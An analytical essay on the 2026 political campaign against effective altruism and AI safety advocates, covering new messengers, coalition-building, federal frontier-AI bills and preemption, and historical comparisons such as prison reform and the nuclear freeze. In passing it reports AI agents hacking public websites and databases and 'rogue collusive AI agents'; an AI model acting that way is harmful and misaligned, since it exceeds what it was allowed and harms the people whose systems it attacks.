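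Sacks's theory also makes new messengers less useful as a defense. If effective altruists secretly manufacture public concern, they would be expected to recruit pastors, parents and company insiders to voice it, so each new messenger looks like further evidence of the plot. Amy Kremer met this problem when critics used the origins of Humans First against her. Attackers have found much less to use against messengers whose message is their own experience. None of them seems to have called Megan Garcia an effective altruist, and it is hard to see what they would gain by doing so.

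### Few defenders

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, defended the movement by listing its record against malaria and poverty and contrasting that record with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) argues that the movement warned a decade ago that AI might not follow human wishes, and that the recent hacks have proved it right. Singer also credits effective altruists with having "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. The White House memo's author had made much the same connection, but as an accusation.

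Singer says that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. But so few Americans are familiar with them that a politician has little to gain by defending it.

The movement's critics on the left disliked the campaign but did not defend the movement. Futrelle mocks the idea that "far-left" billionaires are plotting to take over the world, then argues that the movement's excesses are much worse than its fears about AI. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres 2026), published four days after Trump's first posts, calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and warns that Anthropic's stock market listing will send it billions of dollars. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy".

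That hostility didn't keep Democrats from taking up AI safety. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for slower AI development the same week. Republicans who favored AI rules also talked about the technology rather than effective altruism. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. One reason the attack on the movement had limited force by then is that senators didn't need to trust an effective altruist to verify that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

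### Did it deter Republicans?

Nolan and Forlini report that public opposition to AI seems to have grown after the campaign began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't isolate the campaign's effect, especially in a month when company leaders were warning of disaster and news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health database. The poll is also weak evidence of how the campaign affected Republican legislators, who know more about effective altruism than their voters do and have more to fear from Trump.

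Some Republican lawmakers openly disagreed with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays an MS NOW report in which more than a dozen said they took AI's risks seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's position "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AIs becoming "an independent species". Thom Tillis said that anyone calling the danger a hoax should look at what Anthropic, which the administration was attacking, had seen.

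A dozen is about 5 percent of the Republicans in Congress, and reporters tend to quote people who are willing to talk. None of the four senators quoted or named in the report, including Hawley, faced voters that November, and Tillis was retiring, so they had less reason to be afraid than House members did.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune is better evidence. On the day of Trump's posts, he said that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he was working with Ted Cruz to reintroduce a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Thune still wanted a "light touch", and he had worked on AI legislation for years, so he didn't need a new messenger to persuade him. But the label "doomer" evidently hadn't kept him from taking up the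 subject.

Hawley went further at a hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he called for new regulations and promoted a coming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. It described him as at odds with much of his party.

Other Republicans dismissed the warnings, but they usually cited the companies' greed. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some Republicans saw the predictions of doom as a money grab, and *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) describes growing suspicion of industry leaders' motives. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the timing was political, with "49 days" left before the election. Sacks had made a similar claim on his podcast the week before, calling the panic a "psyop" tied to election season. His claim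 that the scare was manufactured seems to have spread further in Congress than his complaint about effective altruism.

This suspicion hurts Amodei and perhaps Coxon, whose warnings come from inside the industry. It does much less damage to a pastor or a bereaved mother. For an advocate who wants to reach these Republicans, independence from AI companies matters more than independence from effective altruists.

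The House left town that week without passing any law on catastrophic risk. The campaign probably wasn't the cause, because Johnson had warned against burdensome rules on September 13, a day before Trump's posts. Still, deterrence is hard to see, because a representative who considers cosponsoring a bill and decides against it leaves no record. Someone could look for the effect by counting the Republicans who joined AI bills before and after September 14 and checking whether the number fell more for bills with visible support from AI safety groups, but I know of no such count.

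### A memo for one reader

Curi and Caputo report that the adviser drafted the White House memo "with Trump in mind". If Trump was the audience, polls of the public and interviews with senators measure the attack's effect on the wrong people. Trump can veto a bill, and his staff decide who gets to see him, so the attack can succeed by keeping an advocate out of the White House, even if most Americans have never heard of it.

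Trump, however, had favored fast AI development from the start. Months before the memo appeared, White House officials had also advised against a meeting with Amodei because they thought he was "a little too weird" for the president. This suggests the memo gave Trump more reasons for a position he already held. But the administration had considered mandatory checks on new models earlier in the year, and some officials had previously put aside their complaints about Anthropic. The memo may have made it harder for those officials to argue for compromise, because they would now seem to be defending effective altruists.

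## Shared demands and different agendas

*Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and Megan Garcia would speak at the same event on September 15, 2026. All three wanted tougher rules for AI companies, but Garcia was asking for laws to protect children, and Sanders had called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Congress could meet both demands and still leave frontier models untested.

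A coalition is a set of groups that coordinate on a common demand. A joint letter is weak evidence of a coalition because signing requires so little of a group. Stronger evidence is a group turning down something it wants because its partners object.

In a parallel campaign, separate groups seek the same result without planning it together. A group meets this definition if it would have made the demand without the others. Some state attorneys general do so in opposing federal preemption, since they were already defending state privacy laws in 2022.

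One demand displaces another when both compete for something limited, such as donations or a committee's time, and one gets less because the other gets more. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this among individual readers, so Congress is the place to look for it.

### Seven demands

| Demand | Prominent backers | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting for frontier models | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Humans First | Opposition to preemption, if overriding state laws is the price of a federal standard |
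| Ban on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, Hinton, Bengio, Bannon | Export controls, if their purpose is to get there before China |
| Chatbot rules for minors | Garcia and other parents, Common Sense Media | Frontier rules, if a deal spares only children's laws from preemption |
| Limits on data centers | Local residents, Sanders, Humans First | Job protection, where construction workers want the work |
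| Job protection | Hawley, Bannon, labor unions | Limits on data centers |
| Export controls | China hawks, AI safety groups, Humans First | A ban that needs China's agreement |
| Opposition to preemption | State officials, Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media | A single federal standard for testing |

Most of these conflicts depend on the terms of a deal. Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law". She worried that Congress would use her cause to get something else passed.

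People who back the same demand can also disagree about what it means. Humans First, for example, rejects the national moratorium on data centers that Sanders wants. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to fail because the two sides disagree about facts, such as data centers' water use, as well as priorities.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Nguyen alongside Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. Rogers says climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on one goal, slowing and reversing global heating. She suggests that groups concerned about AI meet regularly to look for a shared goal. PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of human-level AI and accepts members with any reason for worrying about AI, provided they support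 that solution.

### Three joint efforts, one organizer

The Future of Life Institute used much the same approach in October 2025. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A short introduction mentioned worries ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. Hinton, Bengio, Susan Rice, Bannon and Glenn Beck all signed.

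The signatories shared this demand, and it was specific enough for a government to accept or refuse. Signing required little of most of them, though. Bannon gave up nothing by signing alongside a former Democratic national security adviser, and neither had to drop another demand.

The "Pro-Human AI Declaration", from the New Orleans meeting in January 2026, is vaguer. It calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Nearly all of the seven demands fit under those headings, which makes the declaration easy to sign but of little help to a senator deciding how to vote on a particular bill.

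The September event, the Pro-Human Assembly, had the widest range of speakers. The program included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just quit Anthropic, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the archbishop of San Francisco, and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted elected officials to make safety "as important as innovation". Her model was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training.

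Marsha Blackburn and Alex Bores were also on the program. Blackburn had once been willing to let states' laws on frontier developers be suspended temporarily, while Bores co-wrote New York's law. The gathering was therefore closer to several separate campaigns appearing together than to a coalition, at least on who should regulate frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization with loose ties to effective altruism, organized all three efforts. It presumably also paid for them, largely with Vitalik Buterin's money, though Curi doesn't name a funder for the assembly. The speakers it brought together had their own followings and reasons for coming.

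### Leicht's case against a movement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that a popular movement would drift away from catastrophic risk. People join a movement for a specific demand and tend to treat any change to it as betrayal. The useful demands in AI policy keep changing, however. Leicht's example is a movement built around regulating models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold he considered already unworkable. (The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress ten months later, starts at 10²⁶, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).)

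A movement's leaders would also struggle to justify a change of course, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to justify moving on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected more tangible causes, such as anger at corporations or worry about the environment, to become the movement's focus. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that did little to prevent catastrophe.

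He also thought organizing would undermine two of AI safety's existing strengths, genuine public support for regulation and the credibility of its experts. He credits public support with defeating the moratorium. If AI safety funders incubated a movement, officials could dismiss all such support as manufactured, including support from people who would have spoken up anyway. Opponents would also hold researchers responsible for the worst behavior of any protester. Studies of the "radical flank effect" suggest that militants can help moderates when outsiders see the two as clearly separate, but shared funders make that separation hard to maintain.

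Some of this soon happened. The following spring, David Sacks accused Humans First of having manufactured support. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Alexander McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that views like Leicht's were typical of AI safety's "anti-politics". He said Congress would act on AI regardless, and the constituencies that organized would shape the law. He argued that AI safety could never match the industry's money, so it needed allies with power of their own. McCoy regards the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centers as "symptoms" of one problem, an unaccountable group of investors and executives.

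John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates have to take "side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to seek out people worried about their children or a nearby data center, because he thinks the direct route has left AI safety "stuck". Sherman also illustrates the danger Leicht describes. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

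McCoy's best point is that unorganized support is easy to ignore. Leicht partly concedes this, telling Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between AI safety insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. He also wants the AI safety movement to have outside help. He recommends narrow groups that can credibly speak for one constituency, and names Encode as a model, with unions campaigning on work and artists on copyright as other possibilities. McCoy wants a coalition, while Leicht would settle for parallel campaigns that the AI safety movement doesn't run.

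### Forty votes against data centers

By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. The industry won one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota. The news site Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

McCoy and Sherman were right that this issue gets people to act. No other demand in the table has won 40 public votes in a day. But the opponents' reasons were unrelated to what a model can do, and companies can still choose among thousands of other places.

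Enough refusals of new data centers could make computing power scarcer and slow AI down, which many people in AI safety would welcome. If refusals delayed one company's data center by six months, the models it planned to train there might arrive six months later, but the company would not have to test them more carefully. It might also build abroad, where American regulators would find the data center harder to inspect. It would then need permission to export the chips, so people who want tight export controls would have a reason to prefer that it build in the United States.

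The votes fit Leicht's prediction of drift but are poor evidence of displacement. Most of the campaigns were local, and the residents who went to zoning meetings would not otherwise have lobbied for audits of frontier developers. The clearest exception is Humans First, which turned from mandatory testing to data centers within two months.

### The federal bills

If Leicht's argument is right, frontier legislation should weaken as more popular causes crowd around it. The opposite happened in Congress between June and December 2026.

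In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to report safety incidents, set up a system of outside audits, and preempted state laws for three years. LawAI, whose analysis helped undo Blackburn's deal in 2025, called the draft the best framework for frontier AI so far but thought preemption made it harmful overall. The Alliance for Secure AI also praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected preemption, and ARI advertised against it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

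This is the closest any of these groups came to passing the test for a coalition, since they turned down much of what they wanted in order to defend a demand they shared with state officials and child-safety campaigners. But they may not have done it for their partners, because California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, which gave AI safety groups their own reason to protect state regulation.

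Others opposed the draft for different reasons. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft did nothing about AI companions, young people's mental health, deepfakes or discrimination, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

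Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks on revisions before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. They narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In September, senators were negotiating a stronger draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

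By December 4 there were three serious frontier bills, and none of them would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main rules for frontier developers | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Incident reports and outside audits | Preempted for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Narrower preemption |
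| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Preempted |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR Act, December | Government approval before release | Stronger laws stand |

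Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable" and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use that power to ban fully automated AI research. This power is the closest any of the bills comes to the October 2025 statement, though officials could choose never to use it.

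Other demands did much worse. The June draft would have made companies disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). That rule amends a labor law, and the July bill was built from the draft's provisions on the Commerce Department, so the bill apparently left it out. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill's emergency powers applied only to catastrophic risk, one measure of which was 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. A chatbot that harmed one teenager at a time would not have met that measure. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills mentions no job protections, data center limits or rules for children's chatbots.

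Lawmakers can also mention a demand without acting on it. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" among the things AI puts at risk, but it would create a program to test advanced models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, partly because the bill would make officials study ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization.

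Children's advocates were not necessarily crowded out. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who introduced the MONITOR Act, had proposed a separate chatbot bill in June with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). Schiff was evidently able to take up both causes within six months, but it is less certain that the Senate will find time to vote on both.

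The bills are evidence against Leicht's fear of drift, since they address catastrophic risk more directly than the June draft did. They are also evidence against McCoy's expectation that organized constituencies would shape the legislation, because most of the text, including phrases like "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", comes from specialists. The sponsors didn't credit a mass movement either. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff said he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and pointed to "rogue collusive AI agents". Public anger may still explain why colleagues who had heard the same warnings began to listen.

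The new allies had a clearer effect on preemption. State officials, parents and populist Republicans had fought it since 2025, and Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, praised the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to write safeguards. The November election also helped, because Democrats will control Congress from January and have less need to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes.

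Giving up preemption may make the bill harder to pass. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although the two are still talking. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, was still arguing for a single national rulebook in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress. They will then need the signature of a president who has backed preemption, and he could offer them the same trade that AI safety groups refused in June.

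## Earlier movements that broadened beyond a stigmatized base

By late 2026, parents, pastors and Republican attorneys general were asking for rules on AI, while Trump's allies still blamed effective altruists. Other American movements have begun with people much of the country distrusted and later won support from other groups. New supporters can join a cause on their own (independent entry), or its existing backers can recruit and pay them (sponsored entry). Old and new supporters can campaign together for one demand (broad alliance). A movement can also expel its stigmatized members (expulsion).

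### Conservatives turn against prisons

In the 1980s and 1990s, American politicians who questioned long prison sentences risked being called "soft on crime". Liberal groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union questioned the sentences anyway, but most Democratic politicians were too afraid of the label to help.

*How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015) traces the change to two Republicans who had been in prison. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, served seven months after the Watergate scandal, became a born-again Christian, and founded a prison ministry in 1976. Pat Nolan had pushed for more prisons as a Republican leader in California's legislature. He then took a plea bargain after an FBI sting, served 25 months, and went to work for Colson.

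They started with problems that already troubled evangelicals, such as limits on prisoners' freedom to worship. They campaigned for a law against prison rape, which Congress passed unanimously in 2003. A law to help released prisoners followed in 2008.

Texas gave them a model. In 2007 analysts expected the state to be 17,700 prison beds short within five years, according to Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012), an earlier article by Dagan and Teles. A Republican and a Democratic legislator persuaded the state to spend about $240 million on addiction treatment and similar programs instead of building three more prisons. The number of prisoners stopped growing. In 2010 a conservative Texas think tank launched a national campaign, Right on Crime, and Nolan recruited Newt Gingrich and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's former attorney general, to sign its principles.

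Dagan and Teles later told the story in a book, *Prison Break*. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016), a review of it, highlights "identity vouching", in which a respected member of a political tribe certifies that a new position is compatible with the tribe's beliefs. (The Republican endorsements in the vaccine experiment worked in much the same way.)

A conservative oilman paid for the Texas think tank's first crime analyst in 2005, and centrist and liberal foundations started supporting the same people only afterward. The foundations let the conservatives choose their own arguments, and they neither hid nor advertised the grants.

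One of the later funders, Open Philanthropy, came from within effective altruism. In 2016 it gave $200,000 to a center that Nolan ran at the American Conservative Union Foundation, and renewals brought the total to $993,000, according to notices from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Nolan had been working on prisons for nearly twenty years by 2016, so the money can't explain his views. Open Philanthropy worried that he would spend too much time on reforms that conservatives liked but that would free few prisoners.

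Critics on both sides suspected hidden motives. Some progressives thought conservative reformers wanted to cut taxes and privatize prisons, according to The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015). In 2026 Fox News quoted a critic who accused Open Philanthropy of quietly funding "radical projects" on criminal justice. Coefficient Giving replied that it had funded Nolan's center, and that President Trump had signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan prison reform, during those years. The reply is accurate, but Nolan's center received less than 1% of the $130 million that Fox counted, and most of the rest went to progressive groups.

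Dagan and Teles report in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* that more than a dozen states had started serious reforms by 2012, and that the US prison population fell every year from 2009 through 2012. Liberal advocates gave up some of their goals. Black Americans made up about 40% of prisoners, but conservative reformers said little about race. Liberal advocates had also wanted to spend the savings on schools and clinics in the neighborhoods that lost the most people to prison, but most of the money went to probation and treatment.

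Luck helped too. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, so Republicans no longer needed the issue to win elections. Police and prosecutors opposed many reforms, but they weren't as important to the Republican Party as oil companies or abortion opponents.

### Evangelicals and the climate

Environmental foundations tried to recruit conservatives too, with much worse results. Many evangelicals associated environmentalism with New Age religion and the secular left. In *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (2015), Bean and Teles recount that a religious environmental coalition formed in 1993 with Catholic, Jewish and mainline Protestant members but no evangelical group, so its founders invited sympathetic evangelicals to create one, the Evangelical Environmental Network.

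In February 2006 the network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, a call for action on global warming whose 86 signers included Rick Warren, one of the country's best-known pastors. The Hewlett Foundation gave $475,000, according to Baptist Press. Hewlett also funded Planned Parenthood, and anti-abortion groups objected. That September the Acton Institute (2006), which promotes free markets to religious audiences, asked why a "pro-abortion foundation" would pay evangelicals to fight global warming. According to The Aquila Report's *Rolling in Green*, the network's president later said that it wouldn't accept money that changed "who we are".

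Bean and Teles think the climate initiative's main problem was its inability to mobilize supporters who would fight for a demand, rather than the grants. It only had the power to bring leaders together. Hewlett also funded their study, which makes its criticism of the donors more believable. Andy Crouch, an editor at the magazine *Christianity Today*, described himself as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". When the broadcaster James Dobson attacked Richard Cizik, the initiative's most visible ally, none of the prominent pastors who had signed publicly criticized Dobson. Their congregations were divided over whether the planet was warming.

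Climate rules also threatened the oil and coal companies that Republicans depended on. Barrett Duke, a Southern Baptist policy director who had been open to the case for action, recalled that Cizik alarmed economic conservatives more than he alarmed religious leaders. Colson had credibility on prisons and the standing to vouch for climate action, but he opposed it. In 2000 he had already signed a declaration that called free markets the best way to care for the earth.

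The House passed a climate bill in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but it died in the Senate a year later. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of conservatives who believed warming had begun fell from about half to 30%. The evangelical campaign was only one of many reasons for the drop, since conservative groups were attacking all of President Obama's plans by then. But Bean and Teles believe the backlash made climate skepticism a firmer part of evangelical identity.

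The donors had wanted signatures in time for a bill, and to get them the network gave up the slower work of persuading churchgoers. Its director said that few foundations would pay for work not tied to a specific policy. A group in Georgia did the slower work on a small scale by helping Southern Baptist churches lower their energy bills. Members of five churches then called their local electric company to oppose three planned coal plants. Two were canceled, partly because of those calls.

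### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign began among arms-control experts and pacifists. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, helped put the idea to voters in western Massachusetts that November. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan carried there the same day.

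Churches gave the nuclear freeze campaign a respectability that pacifists lacked. A national assembly of Presbyterians endorsed it in 1981, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze*. Catholic bishops condemned the arms race, and the evangelist Billy Graham spoke in favor of a freeze. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. That fall, voters in eight of nine states approved referendums calling for a freeze.

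Opponents tried to link the campaign to Moscow. Reagan said there was "plenty of evidence" of foreign involvement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, though he also said the great majority of supporters were sincere. The FBI concluded in 1983 that the Soviets had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

Church support made the freeze campaign's backers hard to insult. In an April 1982 memo, a White House aide advised against deriding them, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another aide wanted to adopt the campaign's language. Reagan backed a rival Senate resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). That wording allowed the weapons buildup to continue until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on cuts.

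The House passed its own freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the resolution wasn't binding and that a late amendment would have ended any freeze that wasn't followed by reductions within a set time. The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983) reported that Reagan called the result "greatly improved" but still refused to support it. A week later Congress authorized money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. Representatives could vote for both because the resolution no longer required an immediate halt. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that fall.

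Historians still disagree about what the campaign achieved. Maar argues that it pushed Reagan toward serious arms control in his second term, while others credit Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The White House memos show that his staff took the campaign seriously, but they can't show that he would have negotiated less without it.

### The CIO expels its communists

Some of the best organizers in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions founded in the 1930s, were communists, a stigmatized group. The CIO's first leader, John L. Lewis, was fairly conservative but hired communists "by the droves", according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2019). *Left Out* (Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin, 2002) finds that communist-led unions were more egalitarian than others in the CIO and did more about racial and sexual inequality. At their height,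 unions with communist-aligned leaders had about 1.4 million members, a quarter of the CIO's total.

Employers had called union organizers "Reds" since before the Russian Revolution, often without evidence, but this time the accusation was partly true. Many communist leaders changed their positions when Moscow did, as when they supported the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, and many hid their party membership. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin point out that secrecy protected the leaders from being fired or beaten up but also made their motives suspect.

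The stigma did more harm after the war. A 1947 law cut unions off from the federal labor board unless their officers swore they weren't communists. Rival unions took advantage, and the electrical workers' union alone faced more than 500 attempts to take over its local branches in two years, according to Kannenberg's *CIO Anticommunist Drive*. In 1948, communists also angered CIO leaders by supporting a third-party candidate against President Truman.

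The CIO expelled two unions in November 1949 and nine more within a year. At the nine unions' hearings, the accusers also acted as judges, and the accused couldn't have defense lawyers or call witnesses until one union went to court. Kannenberg puts the expelled unions' membership at about a million, but the publisher's summary of Rosswurm's *The CIO's Left-Led Unions* gives 750,000.

The CIO stayed on good terms with the Democratic Party, but its growth slowed, and in 1955 it merged with the older federation it had broken away from. Its campaign to organize the South failed. Kannenberg links this to the expulsions, but the campaign had started in 1946, so they can't be the whole explanation. Kannenberg reports that most historians now think the infighting badly damaged American labor. Robert Zieger agrees about the damage but thinks the CIO was right to oppose Stalinism.

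### Comparing the routes with AI safety

| Route | Earlier case | Closest AI counterpart | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entry | Prison reform | Bereaved parents and state attorneys general | They want more regulation, while prison reformers wanted less government |
| Sponsored entry | Evangelical Climate Initiative | Humans First | Its chair had organized mass protests before |
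| Broad alliance | Nuclear freeze | Future of Life Institute's "pro-human" events | The freeze campaign had one central demand and a far larger membership |
| Expulsion | The CIO's purge | Center for AI Safety's break with effective altruism | The center gave up a funder, not a million members |

Prison reformers and climate evangelicals both took grants from foundations that many conservatives disliked, so outside money doesn't explain why only the prison reformers succeeded. But thousands of evangelicals had volunteered in prisons and would defend the people who spoke for them, while the pastors who signed the climate statement had no such support. The comparable question for Humans First is whether the people who came out against data centers in July 2026 would also come out for mandatory testing of AI models.

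Megan Garcia and the attorneys general share the prison reformers' main strength, because they had their own reasons to act before AI safety groups offered any help. But they face stronger opposition within the Republican Party than the reformers did. Technology investors have influence with Trump and donate heavily to politics, much as oil companies did during the climate fight. Dagan and Teles doubted that their model would work for any cause that needed more regulation.

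The fight over preemption fits their prediction. Republicans could oppose preemption to protect states from Washington, but mandatory approval of new models, which Trump's own allies sought and he refused, would give Washington more power. The prediction may still prove too pessimistic, because the technology industry is a newer partner for Republicans than oil was, and many Republican voters already distrust it.

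The "pro-human" campaign could run into the same problem as the freeze campaign. A politician can easily say that AI should serve people and then vote against testing it. Campaigners could make this harder by announcing which votes they will judge politicians by before inviting them on stage. If the freeze campaign had done this with the MX missile, it would have had fewer supporters in Congress but would have known which ones it could rely on.

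These four cases can't establish a rule. They were hand-picked and leave out every movement that took the same routes with different results. Luck affected each one. Falling crime helped prison reformers, while the Soviet Union hurt the freeze campaign by shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983. The contrast between prisons and climate also depends heavily on one scholar, Steven Teles, who co-wrote both studies and may have noticed facts that fit his theory more readily than facts that didn't.

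Effective altruists are also a different kind of base from the communists, who led unions with more than a million dues-paying members and whom ordinary Americans could identify. Effective altruists supplied AI safety with money, researchers and staff, but few voters have heard of them, so new messengers have to build a mass following for AI safety almost from scratch.

Expulsion would also work differently in AI safety, which has no convention that could vote anyone out. Each organization can only decide whose money to refuse, and one that turned down Coefficient Giving could become more dependent on donors from AI companies.
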